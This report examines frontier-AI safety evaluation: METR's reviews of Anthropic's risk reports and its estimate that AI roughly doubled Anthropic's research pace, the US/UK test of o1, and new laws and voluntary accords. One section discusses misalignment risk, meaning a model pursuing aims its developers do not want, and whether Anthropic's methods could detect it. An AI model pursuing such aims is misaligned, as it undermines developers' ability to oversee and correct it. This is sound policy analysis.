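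Staff surveys are a poor replacement for tests. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

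Harder tests can restore some of the lost information. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and warned that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and some that depended on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR can still find work that the best models do badly, but people have to grade much of it, which makes these tests slower and more subjective than automated checks of code.

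### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's own case for safety in two projects in late 2026. The first, published on 20 October, reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers do not want. Anthropic had judged the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

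So the argument still depended largely on the models' limited abilities, as the companies' arguments about biology had until May 2025. METR's next project measured how quickly those abilities were growing.

Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

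The main public evidence on capability growth was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

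METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

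Lewis's objection applies strongly here, because "twice as fast" assumes that one point means the same at both ends of the index. The wide range of estimates also makes an exact factor of two doubtful. But METR had seen more evidence than it could publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders must therefore rely on METR's judgement for the strongest part of the case.

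Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could argue that capabilities took one step up with Claude Mythos and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Tests of released models can therefore miss a change in pace while it is happening.

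Anthropic's public account had also been less worrying than its private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a speedup above two was plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

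The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly already crossed this early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

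### The joint government test of o1

METR could criticise Anthropic but could not stop it from releasing a model. Governments could not stop OpenAI from releasing o1 either. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but the agreements were voluntary. The US institute and its UK counterpart then tested o1 together.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly compared o1's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development with those of models already on the market. They counted a cybersecurity task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

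| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges for technical non-experts | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking challenges for people with 1–3 years' experience | 46% in the summary, 36% in the detailed results | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models, where 100% matches the best human result | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
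| UK: machine-learning tasks | 2% | 2% |

o1's only clear lead was on the US hacking challenges. It solved every challenge that any of the other models solved and three more, all in cryptography. Overall, it was not much more dangerous than what people could already use, at least in the version and set-up the institutes tested. That version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adapted their software, but thought a better-optimised version might do better.

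The biology results matter more for OpenAI's Medium rating. The US institute found o1 below human experts on four of five sets of questions and about equal on the fifth, which tested reading data from tables. One of the four was Cloning Scenarios, the only September test that o1-preview had clearly failed. But o1 matched the experts on Cloning Scenarios when the institute gave it DNA software and took its most common answer from 20 attempts. The comparison is imprecise because the set had only 33 questions, but it supports Righetti's doubts about using that test to rule out danger. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

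The institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release. They wrote that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". The US institute remained uncertain what the biology scores meant for real-world risk and called for studies of people doing laboratory work.

The institutes' advice was useful but not binding, so OpenAI could have released o1 whatever they found. Which models were tested also depended on the companies. METR's list of its evaluation reports includes o1-preview, o1 and o3, but not Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent.

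### Laws and agreements since 2025

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of very large models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, 17 days after OpenAI released o1-preview.

The later measures mostly require companies to disclose information and follow their own procedures.

| Measure | Start | Main requirement | Power to stop a release |
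|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report test results and serious incidents | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
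| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | None on paper |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary commitments, including outside auditors | None |

No measure in the table applied to the releases from o1-preview to ChatGPT Agent. The European Commission published its code of practice a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, but the legal duties took effect 16 days after the release. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was OpenAI's first major model to launch with those duties in force. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

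The European code would probably have affected o3 most if it had applied earlier. Under the code, companies should leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests, including poor elicitation, before they accept a risk. OpenAI's framework had no such margin, and o3 was close to the High threshold. By OpenAI's count, METR had about 11 business days with o3, while the code gives 20 as appropriate for most outside evaluations. The code is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but the AI Act's duties apply even to companies that don't sign.

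SB 53 would have changed less. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published enough to show which of these models qualified. Both companies were already publishing frameworks and system cards. The main difference is that a large developer must now comply with its own framework or risk a fine. It can still change the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law would therefore still have allowed Anthropic to narrow its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, as it did.

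The New York legislature's bill originally banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that removed the ban and made it similar to California's law.

The US government acted more forcefully in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

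This shows that a government can stop a leading model, at least for a few weeks. The export-control statute dates from 2018, so US officials arguably had this power when OpenAI released o1, but they did not use it on any of the 2024 and 2025 releases described here. This power is a poor substitute for a release standard. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), officials would not disclose how the voluntary access system worked, so developers and the public could not tell which test results would lead the government to intervene.

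President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors might have caught o1's mismatched checkpoints, but the accord is voluntary. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) write that the administration is encouraging companies to police themselves.

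### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow-moving institutions need not be a disaster. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on people and organisations changing how they work, which took decades with electricity, and it is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Models can therefore improve quickly on tests while their effects on the world arrive gradually, giving society time to adapt.

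They also argue that developers cannot make a model safe against misuse by training alone, because the model often lacks the context to tell harmful uses from harmless ones. They would put the main defences elsewhere and make society more resilient. For biological weapons, that could mean screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks sooner.

Active Site's laboratory trial fits this argument well, since models helped novices much less than experts had expected. So do METR's tests of judgement. Kapoor told reporters that he welcomed those tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks. The acceleration at Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't necessarily mean that everything else is changing twice as fast.

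The argument is less reassuring about release decisions, because gradual adoption protects society when harm depends on many organisations changing their habits, and a biological attack could need only one persistent group with a subscription. OpenAI made ChatGPT Agent available to paying customers within weeks, and the safeguards had to work from the first day. Physical obstacles might still stop such a group, but nobody had measured them well when the companies made their decisions.

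AI companies are another difficult case because they adopt new models for their own research almost at once, without the delays found in a hospital or a bank. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, AI companies' fast adoption is leaving everyone else less time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that other industries would still adopt the models slowly, even if benchmark progress sped up. The public evidence cannot yet settle this, because METR measured progress on the models and not their effects outside Anthropic.

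### Voluntary rules under competition

Other critics doubt that companies will keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. A company that delays a model loses customers and revenue, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Its rivals may release a similar model anyway, so the delay may not reduce the risk much. On these critics' view, a company will rewrite a safety rule, perhaps for sincere reasons, once the rule would stop it from doing something important.

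Anthropic came close to making this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI had already added its clause on rivals' releases. Both companies had described their earlier rules as limits on their own behaviour.

However, in 2025 Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High, although no law required either step. Both companies accepted that their safeguards would block some harmless biology questions. By late August, Google DeepMind and xAI had also begun to rely on safeguards. Competition may have helped, because a company without such safeguards would have looked reckless compared with the others.

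OpenAI and Anthropic were more willing to add safeguards than to delay releases. They generally strengthened the classifiers, monitoring and account bans that allowed releases to go ahead, but made commitments that could have stopped a release weaker or more flexible. Neither company has published evidence that it postponed any of the releases from o1-preview to ChatGPT Agent because of a dangerous-capability result.

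Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 does not fully fit either view. Chan and Huamani report that on 12 September Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR was then inside Anthropic and was finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. On 30 November Amodei announced a pause in releases, the kind of costly step that critics expect competition to prevent. But the pause did not cover research, and Anthropic can end it at any time.
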